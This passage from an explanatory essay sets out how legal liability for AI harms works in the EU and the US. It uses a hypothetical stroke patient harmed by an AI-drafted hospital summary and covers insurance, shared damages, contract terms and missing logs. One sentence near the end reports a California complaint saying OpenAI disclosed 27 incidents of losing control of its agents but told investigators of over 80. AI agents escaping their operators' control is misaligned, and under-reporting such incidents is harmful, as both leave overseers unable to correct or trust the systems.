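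Weil accepts part of this. A developer could not pay for the damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, and liability beyond what it can pay adds no deterrence. He would require developers to carry insurance from the time they first use a model internally. Some risks are too large or too closely linked to insure, so he would also let courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company ran such a risk. But an insurance requirement would amount to a ban if insurers refused to sell the cover. Punitive damages come only after an accident small enough for the company to survive, and a catastrophe may happen first.

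Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a more limited approach, which Weil supports. They apply when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it. The developer is liable, however careful it was, if neither the user nor any company in between intended the conduct or was negligent about it. In the earlier example with invented figures, this rule would lead both companies to act. The integrator would buy its $1,000 check, because otherwise a court would find it negligent and it would face at least $4,000 in expected liability. The developer would be liable for the remaining accidents, so it would spend $2,000 to cut its expected liability from $7,000 to $1,000. The total cost would be $4,000, the lowest possible, and no judge would have to work out each company's share. But the rule depends on courts being able to tell whether an integrator was careful.

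### One harmful summary under both systems

Liability in the stroke case depends heavily on where the patient lives. The developer knew that its model dropped medicines from long notes but did not disclose this, the firm had no check against the prescribing record, and the hospital had doubled the number of drafts each doctor reviewed. This example assumes that the firm first sold the tool after 8 December 2026.

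| Possible defendant | EU law | US law | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and doctor | National negligence or medical law | Malpractice or negligence | Notes, signed summary, staffing records |
| Firm | Liable without fault if the tool was defective | Negligence; product liability if the court treats the tool as a product | Prompt, code, any stored requests and drafts |
| Developer | Liable without fault if the model was a defective component | Liable if the model was defective or the developer helped to integrate it; perhaps for not warning | Test results on long notes |
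| Host | Possibly liable as the supplier of a connected service | Negligence, for instance over a careless update | Version log, filter settings |

In Europe, the firm would probably argue that the tool only produces drafts and that its instructions tell doctors to check them. A court has to consider those instructions, but also how people can be expected to use the tool, and busy doctors can be expected to miss errors. The developer would blame the firm's design. It could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness, because its own tests had found it. If the developer has no base in the EU, the patient may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative there.

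In the United States, the patient would most likely sue the hospital and the doctor first, because malpractice law is well established. Her negligence claim against the firm would be fairly strong, because checking against the prescribing record is an obvious and inexpensive precaution. The developer would be the hardest to hold liable. She would have to show that the model was defective or that the developer had worked closely with the firm, unless a court accepted that the developer had a duty to warn.

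Suppose her losses are €1 million and the firm can pay only €200,000. Under the EU directive, if the developer is also liable, she can collect the remaining €800,000 from the developer, which then has a claim against a bankrupt firm. Some American states let her collect the whole sum from any liable defendant, while others limit each defendant to its own share. In a state with separate shares, a jury might assign 40% of a $1 million loss to the hospital, 40% to the firm and 20% to the developer. She would receive $400,000 from the hospital, $200,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the firm, which can pay no more, and lose the other $200,000.

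If the firm could pay in full, the contract might decide who ultimately bore the cost. Dickinson Wright quotes one large AI provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms do not bind the patient, but they could prevent the firm from recovering anything from the developer, which would then have little financial reason to train its model on longer notes.

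### Legal duty without the records

All these claims depend on records that may not exist, or that another company may hold. Piernot and Ana Jankov observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved or the later processing. If the firm kept only the drafts, it could not prove whether the March model or its replacement wrote the one that harmed the patient. It might then be unable to defend itself, or to show that the developer or the host should pay.

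The European Union's directive makes it easier for the patient to prove her case. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when she has shown that it is likely. Defendants can try to rebut either presumption.

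But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The firm cannot hand over a version log it never received, and the directive does not penalise it for failing to ask for one. The patient could also sue the host to get the log, if she knew which company the host was. The 2019 expert group proposed a stricter rule, under which missing records would count against the party that should have kept them. That rule would have given the firm a strong reason to demand the log from the host before anything went wrong.

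Evidence may also be lost before the patient sues. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems, but generally for a minimum of only six months. A patient who consulted a lawyer nine months after her stroke might find the logs gone.

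The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also makes a defect harder to prove. Under the directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. The directive starts to apply in December 2026, but the high-risk rules will apply a year or more later. Until then, a patient can rely on other safety laws, such as those for medical devices, if they cover the tool.

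American litigants can demand documents from their opponents and subpoena other companies, but only after starting an expensive lawsuit. Public authorities are better placed to get information. According to IBTimes UK, California says in its complaint that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. If so, outsiders relying on the company's publications would have known about only about a third of them.

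The firm could close some of the gap at little cost by storing the model version, the prompt version and a list of the pages it sent with each draft. The Groningen hospital discharges about 55,000 patients a year, so three years of records would come to about 165,000 short entries, which a laptop could hold. The patients' notes could stay in the hospital's files. The model version would still be only the name the supplier gave it. If that name was an alias, the record could show the same name before and after the change that caused the harm.
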